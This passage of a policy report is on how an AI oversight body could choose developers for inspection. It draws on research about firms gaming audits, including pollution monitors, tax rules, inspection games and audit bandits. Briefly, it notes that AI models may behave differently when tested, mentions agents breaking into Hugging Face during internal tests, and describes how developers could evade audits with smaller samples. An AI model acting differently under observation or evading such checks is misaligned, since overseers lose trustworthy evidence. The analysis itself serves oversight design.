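The regulator can make this kind of gaming less rewarding by scoring facts and ignoring tone. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers may reduce managers' discretion over financial statements, because figures are easier to verify than style. Similarly, if a card names the outside tester who checked a model for biological risks, an official can confirm this by telephone, whereas a description of the testing as "rigorous" can't be confirmed that way. Penalties for false statements should also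 help, since companies at greater risk of a lawsuit changed their wording less.

#### Incidents that nobody reports

If the score counts reported incidents, a developer that searches its logs carefully will seem more dangerous than one that never checks them. Similarly, the polluters that sent in no discharge reports never appeared to exceed their limits.

A selection model should treat a missing report as an unknown number of incidents, not as zero. It could also give more weight to incidents revealed by outsiders. Suppose one developer reports 20 incidents, and victims and journalists later reveal one more. Another reports two, and outsiders reveal three. The second developer has fewer known incidents, but it reported only two of the five, so it should probably get the higher inspection score.

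### Behaving well only when watched

The US EPA sets limits on fine particles in the air, and areas that exceed them face costly controls. Many monitoring stations measure only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these stations between 2001 and 2013.

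Zou found that pollution around stations that measured one day in six was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The schedule is the most likely cause, because few other things follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around stations that measured every day, and when a one-in-six station closed, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Local governments probably helped to create the gap, because cities were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy.

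Most of the gap came from pollution falling on monitored days, not from factories postponing it to other days. The schedule therefore improved the air somewhat, but on only one day in six, so the monitor readings overstated how clean the air usually was.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for the same problem in data from 2014 to 2020. At stations that measured one day in three, air pollution was about 9% higher on off-days. The result for stations that measured one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had found no significant gap at the one-in-three stations, so the size of the effect at each type of station is uncertain. In a separate check of individual stations, 35.7% of the 423 that measured intermittently had worse air on average when they were off, compared with 3.6% of the 609 daily stations.

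Even at stations scheduled to monitor every day, the air was about 4% worse on average when the monitors were off. Polluters can't have timed their emissions to a schedule of off-days, because these stations have none. The inspector general suggests that local agencies may be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, but did not accuse any particular station of cheating. Extreme smoke or heat might also stop a monitor working. Whatever the cause, 18% of the stations with worse air when they were off would have shown their area breaking the limits if they had recorded the difference.

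An AI developer that knows when inspectors will arrive could tighten its safeguards for the visit and relax them afterwards. AI models may also behave differently when tested, whether or not their developers intend it. The closest equivalent to satellite monitoring would be for testers to buy ordinary access to the product without identifying themselves, then compare its behaviour with what inspectors saw. But this works only for products on sale, so it would not have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

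### Testing audit rules against simulated firms

The inspector general recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule and regularly compare monitor readings with independent measurements, and the EPA agreed to do both. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) provides a way to test such remedies on simulated firms before trying them on real ones.

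In each of 12 rounds, a simulated firm reports a figure between 0 and 1 and the number of cases it is based on, *n*. The auditor chooses which rounds to audit, learns the true figure in those rounds, and flags the report if it differs from the true figure by more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the reported figure. This is the usual 95% margin of error, which widens as *n* gets smaller.

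Burnat and Davidson paired five kinds of misreporting with five audit policies and ran each pairing 30 times. The table below gives the average number of rounds before the auditor noticed three of these kinds, all of which exaggerate by 0.05.

| Audit policy | Exaggerates every round | Exaggerates only between known audits | Exaggerates and uses a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
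| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| More audits after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never | Never |

A firm that knew the audit dates escaped detection under every policy, even random selection, because the auditor had announced the dates drawn. When the auditor kept the random dates private, the firm had to guess them and was caught in every run. This took 2.1 rounds on average if the firm behaved honestly on the dates it guessed, and 1.3 if it exaggerated throughout. Random selection therefore stops this kind of gaming only if the dates stay secret.

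Keeping dates secret doesn't stop a developer from avoiding detection by testing a smaller sample. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, but the true figure is 85%. If it tested 1,000 requests, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, so the 5-point gap leads the auditor to flag the report. If it tested 100, the margin is 5.9 points and the report passes. Only the policy with a minimum sample size caught this, and that policy would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to test. An AI oversight body could instead set the number of tests or run them itself.

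The other two kinds of misreporting were harder to catch than constant exaggeration. Auditing every third round took 2.7 rounds to catch a firm that chose the most flattering of five defensible measurements each round, and 6.4 rounds to catch one that reported figures that were two rounds old.

Sampling error can also make honest firms look guilty. Under policies with four audits, the standard margin flagged between 16% and 20% of honest firms at least once. A stricter margin cut this to 6.5% or less but took longer to catch the firm that picked flattering measurements.

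Burnat and Davidson wrote the firms' strategies in advance and included no profits or fines, so the benchmark can't show how often real firms behave like this or whether they would profit from it. Its auditor also learns the exact truth at every audit, which no inspector of a frontier laboratory could expect to do.

### When a known rule improves compliance

Disclosing an audit rule can also make people more honest. Italy disclosed such a rule in its Sector Studies, a tax system for small firms and the self-employed. Each year a firm entered details of its business into government software, which estimated how much revenue a firm of that kind should have had. If the firm declared at least that amount, the law protected it from audits under the system. Firms learned the figure only after the year had ended, when they could still change what they declared but not what they had sold.

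Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Many firms declared exactly the estimated revenue or just above it. Some of them would have declared less if the figure had been secret, and others more. To find out which effect was larger, the researchers modelled how firms weigh the tax they save against the risk of an audit, and estimated that disclosure raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7% on average.

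A reform provides a second test that depends less on the model. From 2011, Italy gave firms above the line more protection and promised more attention to those below it, introducing the change in some sectors before others. Firms that had been below the line declared more, while those above it tended to declare less. Overall, reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years.

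Firms in Spain and Italy both bunched at a known threshold, but they escaped scrutiny by declaring less in Spain and more in Italy. A regulator that expects firms to respond to its criteria should try to choose criteria that make truthful reporting the easiest way for firms to lower their score.

AI developers could respond similarly if inspections depended on incident reports. Suppose developers of a certain size usually report about 40 minor incidents a year, and the oversight body announces that it is more likely to inspect those that report fewer. A developer that had been reporting ten would have a reason to look harder for incidents. It might also add trivial incidents until it reached 40, and a developer that had been reporting 70 might stop at 40, like the Italian firms that started above the threshold.

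Fuller reporting helps a tax authority more directly than it helps an AI regulator. A firm that declares more revenue owes more tax, so the declaration itself achieves much of what the authority wants. When an AI developer reports more incidents, the regulator has better information, but someone still has to fix the causes.

### How a regulator can recognise gaming

Bunching is the easiest sign of gaming to look for, because it requires only the reported figures. Too few models are near the compute threshold for it to be very useful there, but it may work better on test results. Developers' safety frameworks often require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a dangerous-capability test. If results from many tests and models bunch just below these cut-offs, officials should ask to see the unpublished runs. Bunching wouldn't prove gaming, since a developer might have deliberately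 weakened a dangerous ability to stay below the cut-off, which is the framework's purpose.

Another sign of gaming is that risk scores improve while the number of incidents stays the same. The regulator should count only incidents that developers can't hide, such as those that victims or journalists reveal. Suppose outsiders reveal 12 incidents in a year, and the average risk score then falls by a third. If the real risk had fallen as much, the regulator would expect about eight incidents the next year. There would still be about an 11% chance of seeing 12 or more, so one such year isn't enough to conclude that developers are gaming the score. The number of users also matters, because a safer model with twice as many users may cause more incidents.

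Comparing targeted inspections with random ones gives the clearest evidence. In the invented example below, inspectors test the safety claims that have the highest risk scores, along with a random sample of all claims.

| Situation | High-scoring claims found false | Random claims found false |
|---|---|---|
| Before developers know the criteria | 50% | 20% |
| Afterwards, if they game the criteria | 25% | 20% |
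| Afterwards, if they become safer | 25% | 10% |

The targeted results are the same in both of the later situations, so a regulator that looked only at these might conclude that it had improved the industry when its selection model had merely stopped working. The regulator can tell the two situations apart by also looking at the random claims.

But a regulator would need many random claims to detect this. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 claims from before the criteria became known and 200 from after. If it sampled two claims on each of six visits a year, collecting them would take more than 30 years. If it sampled twenty on each visit, it would still need at least three years.

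Random inspections also miss two of the four ways firms respond. If developers know when inspectors are coming and prepare for the whole visit, claims checked at random will look as good as the targeted ones, so the regulator also needs unannounced tests or outside evidence. Random inspections also miss developers that have left the regulated group, because they are no longer on the list the regulator samples from. To find them, the regulator would have to check developers just outside the group, for instance by asking for compute records from a few whose models are highly capable but officially too small to be regulated.

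## Setting the odds of inspection and revising them as firms adapt

Random inspections help a regulator recognise gaming, and they also affect how many developers break the rules. A developer that is sure it won't be inspected has little reason to fear even a large fine. A regulator with six inspections a year must therefore set the odds of inspection for each of its 30 developers, including those with low risk scores.

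### When a breach pays

The standard way to set these odds goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment they can expect. Suppose a developer gains *G* from a breach, such as the money it saves by skipping a safety test, and pays a penalty *F* if inspectors catch it. They catch it only if they inspect, which has probability *q*, and then notice the breach, which has probability *d*. The expected penalty is *q* × *d* × *F*, so a developer that cares only about money will comply if

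*q* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If skipping the test saves a developer €60 million, the penalty is €300 million and inspectors notice 80% of breaches, the odds of inspection must be at least 60/(0.8 × 300), or 25%, to deter the breach. Six inspections a year shared equally among 30 developers give odds of only 20% and an expected penalty of €48 million, so the breach still pays. The regulator could close the gap with 7.5 inspections a year, a penalty of €375 million, or inspectors who never miss the breach. An inspectorate that notices 40% of breaches would deter them as much by improving its testing to notice 80% as by doubling its inspections.

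Inspectors may also take away the gain, for example by keeping the model off the market until the developer has tested it. A developer then loses *F* + *G* when caught, and the odds needed to deter this breach fall to about 21%.

Under the AI Act's cap on fines, only a company with a turnover of at least €10 billion can face a €300 million penalty. For a company with a turnover of less than €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, and 20% odds of inspection make the expected penalty at most €2.4 million. A serious safety test could easily cost more than that. To deter such a company, the AI Office would have to raise the odds of inspection or threaten to restrict its model.

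Real developers may misjudge the odds of inspection, worry about their reputation, or break a rule without knowing it. The condition still helps identify cases where the odds are obviously too low.

### Why inspections have to be unpredictable

If the regulator expects every developer to comply, inspections look like a waste of staff, so it stops them. Developers can then benefit from breaking the rules, and once they start to, inspections become worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on always doing the same thing, because the other would take advantage of it. Economists call this an inspection game, and in its equilibrium both sides choose at random.

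Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, solve a version of the game in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. The same mathematics applies to a developer and a regulator. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

Suppose the regulator values finding a breach at ten times the cost of an inspection. Since inspectors notice 80% of breaches, an inspection is worth its cost if the chance of a breach is at least 1/(10 × 0.8), or 12.5%. The developer from the earlier example is indifferent between complying and breaking the rule when the chance of inspection is 25%. In equilibrium, the developer breaks the rule 12.5% of the time and the regulator inspects 25% of the time.

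Doubling the penalty would halve the inspection odds to 12.5% but leave the breach rate unchanged, because that rate depends only on what inspections cost and achieve for the regulator. If breaches became rarer, the regulator would inspect less until they rose to their previous rate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so the two sides may keep adjusting to each other in cycles and never reach it.

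A regulator can do much better by committing to its odds of inspection in advance. If it promises a 26% chance of inspection and keeps that promise, the developer always complies, so the breach rate falls from 12.5% to zero with almost no change in the number of inspections. The promise is hard to keep because nearly all the inspections will then find nothing, and a finance ministry that judges inspectors by how often they find breaches will want to cut inspections. The regulator could protect itself by fixing the number of random inspections in a published rule and having an outsider witness the draw.

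An inspector can commit to the odds without announcing who will be inspected or when. In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, the simulated firms that knew their audit dates escaped detection even though the dates were chosen by lottery.

### What a developer gains by leaving the list

Now suppose the regulator uses a selection model. It always inspects the four developers with the highest risk scores and, if the law allows, draws two of the other 26 by lot. Assume an inspection has an 80% chance of detecting a breach and the penalty is €300 million. A developer in breach then faces an expected penalty of €240 million if it is in the top four. Outside the top four, its chance of inspection is 2/26, or 7.7%, and its expected penalty is about €18.5 million. Staying out of the top four therefore saves a developer in breach about €221.5 million in expected penalties, while a compliant developer avoids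 only the inconvenience of an inspection.

The table compares this with other ways to use six inspections.

| How the regulator uses six inspections | Expected penalty, top scorers | Expected penalty, others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top six for certain | €240m | €0 | €240m |
| Top four for certain, two of the other 26 by lot | €240m | €18.5m | €221.5m |
| Top two for certain, four of the other 28 by lot | €240m | €34.3m | €205.7m |
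| Top four at odds of 60% each, the other 26 at about 14% each | €144m | €33.2m | €110.8m |
| All six by lot | €48m | €48m | €0 |

The difference is more than most developers would spend on gaming, because they could fix the breach instead. If fixing it costs €60 million, a developer on the four-name list would prefer to game the score only if that cost less than €41.5 million, since it would still face an expected penalty of €18.5 million afterwards. But rewriting some documents or training a slightly smaller model should cost much less than €41.5 million.

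In the fourth row, no developer is certain to be inspected or certain to escape inspection, and higher scores bring higher odds of inspection. This halves the reward for leaving the top group and nearly doubles the expected penalty outside it. But each top scorer has a 40% chance of no inspection, which would be hard to defend if the regulator suspected a catastrophic weakness. It makes sense to inspect a developer under that suspicion for certain and use graded odds for the rest.

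None of these plans would deter a €60 million breach by a low-scoring developer, for whom other sources of detection matter more. Suppose a whistleblower or journalist exposes one in five of the breaches that inspectors miss, and the penalty is the same. Under the plan with four certain inspections, the expected penalty for a developer off the list then rises from €18.5 million to about €75 million, which makes compliance cheaper than the breach. Moving one more inspection from the list to the lottery instead would raise it only to €26.7 million.

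A regulator with six inspections should probably choose the developers for one or two of them by lot, mainly to ensure that no developer's odds are zero, and also to protect whistleblowers. It should also keep a developer it has just inspected in the next draw. Otherwise the developer knows it is safe from inspection for a year, much like the taxpayers in the "bomb-crater" experiments.

### Designing the score and the checks together

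A regulator can also reduce gaming by changing the score. The usual advice is to give less weight to an input that firms can fake, or to drop it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that this can waste useful information, and proposes keeping the input and checking it often enough that faking it isn't worthwhile.

In the paper's example, a loan applicant's score is slightly too low. The applicant can raise it honestly by earning a credential or, at a higher cost, by increasing their income. They can also lie by overstating their income or assets. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught in a lie is worth −1, so getting caught leaves them 2 worse off than getting away with it. A 5% chance of detection therefore adds 0.1 to the expected cost of a lie, and a 40% chance adds 0.8.

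| Way to close the gap | Cost with no checks | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An applicant who overstates their assets when the chance of detection is 5% will earn the credential instead when the chance rises to 40%, even though the score and the burden of being honest haven't changed.

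The lender can deter lies about assets by detecting 20% of them, rather than 40%. Overstating assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a 20% chance of losing 2 cancels that advantage. For income, 15% is enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checking beyond these levels deters nobody else and only leads to more false accusations against honest applicants. The lender also needs to reach the required level for both inputs. If it detected 40% of lies about assets but only 5% of lies about income, the applicant would lie about income at a cost of 0.4.

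The right amount of checking also depends on how the score weights each item. If the lender gave assets twice the weight, a lie half as big would close the gap and would cost 0.1 instead of 0.2. The lender would then need to detect 25% of lies about assets.

An AI oversight body could apply this to system cards. If naming an outside tester lowers a developer's risk score, officials could phone the testers in a random share of cases, and increase that share if they gave this input more weight. A call costs much less than an inspection, so the body could check far more than six reports a year. It would also have to run random checks on every other input that a developer could fake instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best way to divide a fixed budget among such checks is computationally intractable when there are many inputs and firms differ in which ones they can fake.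 A regulator with only a few inputs can calculate the best division exactly.

In this model, a 10% chance of losing 4 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer the harsher penalty because it allows fewer checks, which cost money. Society as a whole does better with more checks and milder penalties, since inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent. A short-staffed AI regulator might be tempted to make up for rare inspections with enormous fines, and one wrong finding could then do serious damage.

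These are theoretical results about people who know the odds, calculate exactly and act only once. If developers underestimate the odds of inspection, checks will deter them less than they should, which is a reason for the regulator to tell them how often it checks.

### Using a developer's inspection record

A developer can get off an inspection list based on risk scores by changing the inputs to its score. If the list is based on past inspections instead, the developer has to pass an inspection to get off it. The economist Winston Harrington analysed this second kind of system in 1988 to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

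*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tests Harrington's model on 114 students. In its version, firms in a lenient group have a 20% chance of inspection each round and pay a fine of 50 for a breach. Firms in a strict group have a 50% chance and pay 300. A firm caught in breach in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back.

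The prospect of leaving the strict group can make a firm comply even when complying costs more than the expected fine. Suppose that complying costs 200 a round, the expected fine in the strict group is 150 a round, and the chance of moving back to the lenient group is 90%. A firm that considered only the current round would break the rule. But passing an inspection would probably return it to the lenient group, where the expected fine for breaking the rule is only 10 a round. In the experiment, each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. A firm that starts in the strict group and always breaks the rule pays 1,500 in total on average, while one that complies whenever it is in the strict group and breaks the rule otherwise pays about 877. If the chance of moving back is only 10%, complying in the strict group raises the total to about 1,737, and the firm is better off never complying.

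The drawback is that the firm complies only in the strict group, where it spends 31% of its time in the long run. It spends the other 69% in the lenient group, breaking the rule. Still, the regulator gets this compliance by inspecting the firm in 29% of rounds on average. If the regulator inspected every firm at that constant rate with a fine of 300, the expected fine would be 88 and a firm with these costs would never comply.

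The students responded to these incentives, but less than the model predicts. The table shows how often they broke the rule in the strict group.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of moving back: predicted | Observed | 90% chance of moving back: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

In the lenient group, students facing these costs broke the rule between 73% and 93% of the time, whereas the model predicts that they always will. Cason and Gangadharan found that students were more likely to choose the better option when it was better by a wide margin. A regulator should therefore not set the odds of inspection exactly at the level where compliance becomes the better option, because many firms will still break the rule.

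Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller that had similar results. Students complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict one, compared with 11% and 63% in the most similar part of the later experiment. Clark, Friesen and Muller also tried a rule under which the regulator never inspects the lenient group but moves firms out of it at random. This rule needed slightly fewer inspections, but Harrington's rule did well on compliance per inspection.

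Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's theory depends heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* instead attributes high compliance to the agency tolerating some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might similarly overlook a late form from a developer that gives outside testers generous access, but competitors could reasonably call that favouritism.

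#### Evidence from air pollution

The EPA uses a record-based system for factories and refineries. It labels repeat offenders "high priority violators", which exposes them to closer scrutiny and higher fines. In an early version of their study of this system, Blundell and colleagues (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that got the label after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had another small release the next year, the label doubled its fine. The refinery lost the label only after making two investments in pollution control.

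The final version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much the system achieves. It uses more than 2.3 million quarterly plant records to estimate what fines, inspections, the label and new equipment cost the plants, then simulates enforcement without the escalation. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its current level, the agency would have to raise fines by 519%.

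These figures depend on the researchers' model of how plants decide when to invest. They are also better evidence about fines than about the odds of inspection, since the simulation made fines equal for all violators. The early version found that making fines escalate even faster would add little.

#### Where a record can mislead an AI regulator

An AI oversight body should let a clean record reduce a firm's odds of inspection only for minor duties such as filing paperwork, where the regulator can tolerate a first breach and punish the second. The odds should stay the same for model security and biological risks, where one breach could be a disaster.

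A firm's record can also be wrong. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a variant of the system with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. If inspectors occasionally accuse innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every time. Any strict list for AI developers therefore needs a way for firms to get off it.

Checking past conduct after finding a violation also helps. In a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues that Cason and Gangadharan cite, people complied more when getting caught led to audits of their earlier returns than when it led to audits of later ones. Someone who knows that only later returns will be checked can cheat until the first audit and then comply. An AI oversight body could require developers to keep test logs for several years, and it could examine the logs of earlier models whenever it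 finds a serious breach.

### Models that learn only from their own choices

Inspection records can also mislead a selection model that uses them to revise the odds, because a regulator learns the results only for the firms it inspects. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple case. A police officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of choosing an area is its share of all the crimes recorded so far. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second. Each discovery makes another visit to the same area more likely, and in the long run the officer goes only to the second area. Almost all recorded crime is then in the second area, although its true share of crime is 52%.

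If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's visits can settle at almost any split between them. The split depends on early luck and the initial records, and later visits never correct it.

A police force that wanted only to make arrests might always send its one officer to the area with slightly more crime. It would then have no way to notice if crime moved, and people in the other area would learn that nobody was coming. Similarly, if an AI regulator inspected only the developers on its usual list, the others would face no expected penalty.

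Reports from outsiders weaken the feedback loop. If residents report crime accurately and their reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 46% of visits, close to its 48% share of crime. If the reports carry only 5% of the weight, it gets 29%. Complaints and whistleblower reports could help an AI oversight body in the same way. Ensign and colleagues show that outside reports alone can't remove the loop, but that correcting the data fed into the model can. Random inspections make one such correction possible by allowing the data to be weighted by the chance of inspection.

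### Inspecting to catch and inspecting to learn

A regulator can use an inspection to catch a likely offender or to test a developer it knows little about. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, but constantly trying new machines wastes money on bad ones.

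In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied the choice with the IRS, which wants both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much goes unpaid nationally. They used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result of every audit a method might choose. Each year, each method picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and its model learned from the results a year later. All methods chose at random for the first two years.

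| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random 10% | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Graded odds | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The graded method groups returns by predicted unpaid tax, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and draws returns at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting the results can give an unbiased estimate. The first three methods found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping margins of error, so selecting returns partly to learn did little to reduce the tax found, at least on these data.

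However, an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Combining the bias with the spread gives a typical error of about 31% for the graded method, 19% for choosing the highest predictions and 10% for the mixed method. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the graded method because public agencies often need an estimate that is right on average, and its errors, unlike a consistent bias, should tend to cancel out over time. Other settings of the method reduced the spread to about 25% but found roughly $1 million less in tax.

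Choosing only the tax returns with the highest predictions worked surprisingly well for finding unpaid tax. One likely reason is that taxpayers and their returns changed from year to year, and the model's mistakes caused some returns to be chosen that otherwise would not have been. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in other settings.

They also tried giving extra priority to returns whose predicted results were uncertain. This led to more audits of people with high incomes but did not recover more tax, possibly because high earners' results vary a lot no matter how many of them the IRS audits. An AI regulator that prioritized uncertain cases might similarly send its inspectors to the frontier laboratories every year, so it should ask whether an inspection would reduce the uncertainty.

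Two random inspections of developers a year are too few for such an estimate, but an oversight body could apply the graded method to safety claims. If inspectors test seven claims on each of six visits a year, they could give every claim at least a small chance of being tested and the suspicious ones a much larger chance. The 42 results would improve the model and provide a rough estimate of how many of the visited developers' claims are false.

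### Changing the rules as firms learn

A regulator will want to update its criteria as it learns, and firms will learn from the updates. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this process with 80 firms that learn by trial and error over 240 periods. Firms choose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it, and sometimes copy profitable competitors. All the parameters are invented, so the results show what could happen under those assumptions and are not estimates for any real industry.

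In his simulation, clearer rules helped firms find the legal limit. The share of firms whose conduct was just inside it rose from 36.7% when the rule was vague to 41.1% when it was clear enough for a computer to apply. Harm to consumers, on a scale made up for the simulation, rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

Ordinary updates, in which the regulator adjusted the limit and the audit rate after seeing harm or clustering, barely changed this behaviour. Firms mostly moved to the new limit. The share of firms near the limit fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and harm fell to 0.194.

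A design intended to prevent gaming did better with the same expected number of audits. It randomised audits near the limit and added an outcome check that let the regulator intervene when a noisy, partly delayed signal showed that a firm was causing harm. The share of firms near the limit fell by 3.2 points and harm fell to 0.177. But about 80% of firms still used a risky strategy, compared with 87% under the clear but unchanging rule.

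He then removed parts of the design one at a time, in a smaller set of runs.

| Design | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit margin and outcome check | 38.3% | 0.177 |
| Outcome check only | 38.9% | 0.179 |
| Random audit margin only | 39.7% | 0.197 |
| A third more audits, with neither | 40.8% | 0.196 |

The outcome check produced most of the improvement, which is not very surprising because it responds directly to the harm that the simulation measures. The number of audits stayed the same, but the regulator intervened against firms more than twice as often as under the unchanging rule, and real interventions take staff time and can lead to appeals. The fall in clustering disappeared when He used a wider band to define "near the limit".

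A regulator that learned by trial and error, as the firms did, also reduced harm, to 0.183. But it changed its rules about 13 times as much as the regulator that made ordinary updates. Developers would find it hard to plan a safety programme around rules that changed so much, so an AI oversight body might do better to revise its criteria on a fixed yearly schedule and vary the inspections in between.

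The outcome check would also be the hardest part to copy for the worst AI risks. A regulator could inspect any developer whose products cause more break-ins and leaks than its risk score predicts. Biological risks may give no such warning, so the regulator would have to test the AI model itself for those risks, whatever the developer's score.

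## Deciding how much of the selection model to disclose

A regulator that fears gaming has a reason to keep its targeting criteria secret, because the risk score should stay informative longer if developers don't know what lowers it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. An official might enter a developer's training compute with an extra zero. The developer would spot the mistake at once if it could see the entry, but otherwise nobody may notice. Developers also can't tell which safety improvements would lead to fewer inspections, so the score does less to encourage improvement. In Italy's tax system, disclosing the audit rule raised declared revenue.

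Officials can game a score as well. Engstrom and Ho recall that Sunnyvale, California, famous in the 1990s for tracking thousands of performance measures, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell, then abandoned the index when the new weights didn't help. An AI oversight body might be tempted to adjust its criteria because they keep selecting a company with powerful allies. Outsiders can question such a change if they have a copy of the old criteria.

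Engstrom and Ho would let courts and the public judge the tool by comparing its results with a random set of cases that staff decide without it, instead of making the agency publish its formula. An AI oversight body would have too few such cases for a useful comparison, and a developer would not learn from it why the regulator chose to inspect them.

### When knowing the criteria helps a firm to cheat

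In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe scoring as a contest of moves and countermoves. The people being scored change what the algorithm measures, and its owner responds, for example by hiding or changing the criteria. The law can encourage or discourage each move, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. On this view, neither secrecy nor disclosure is always right. A regulator could stop most gaming by scoring developers only on their age and home country, but it would then inspect some of them for things they cannot change.

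In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are more sceptical of secrecy. They argue that people can game algorithms in fewer situations than governments and companies usually claim. Gaming is a danger when an input is only loosely related to what the decision-maker cares about, people can easily change it, and the change would lead to a wrong decision. The table applies this reasoning to some inputs that a model might use to select AI developers for inspection.

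| Input to the risk score | Cheapest way to improve it | Likely result of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a system card | Rewrite the card | The input becomes useless |
| Number of incidents reported | Report fewer | The score misses some dangerous developers |
| Outside test for biological risks | Hire a tester | More testing, some of it by lenient testers |
| Time taken to fix security flaws that outsiders found | Fix them faster | Better security |
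| Result of a safety test that the regulator runs | Train the model on the questions, if they leak | Safer models, as long as the questions stay secret |

Secrecy about the selection model's inputs is most useful for tone and incident counts, which a developer can change in an afternoon. It does harm for repair times, because the regulator wants developers to respond by making repairs faster. If the regulator runs its own safety test, it can announce that it will check whether AI models help with biological weapons and keep only the questions secret.

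Secrecy also works badly in a small industry. Suppose the regulator sends safety questions to every developer that meets one secret criterion, and a law firm can list 20 plausible criteria, including the right one, each of which applies to about half of developers. The firm has ten developers as clients and knows which of them received the questions. Each wrong criterion has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results by luck, so the firm has about a 98% chance of ruling out all the wrong ones.

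Developers would take longer to work out a score with many weights and a lottery. But inspectors' questions also reveal what they worry about, and a frontier laboratory that hears from the regulator several times a year will learn much more from them than a small developer that gets one letter in three years. The criteria may therefore stay secret mainly from small developers with few lawyers.

### An experiment with rules that people could fool

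In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured the harm from disclosing a prediction rule by paying people in Kenya to fool it. Many Kenyan lenders use phone apps to set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones. The researchers built a similar app and installed it on the phones of about 1,500 volunteers.

At first the volunteers' pay did not depend on how they used their phones, so the researchers could see their normal habits and learn which ones predicted characteristics such as income. The app then paid them for individual habits, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily they could change each habit. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours did.

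In the last stage, volunteers could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the rule classed them as, for example, high earners. Some knew only the target, while others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed how much each change would earn. Among those who saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 38.5% among those who didn't. Secrecy therefore prevented much of the gaming, at least among people who had only a week to work out the rule.

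#### A rule that expects manipulation

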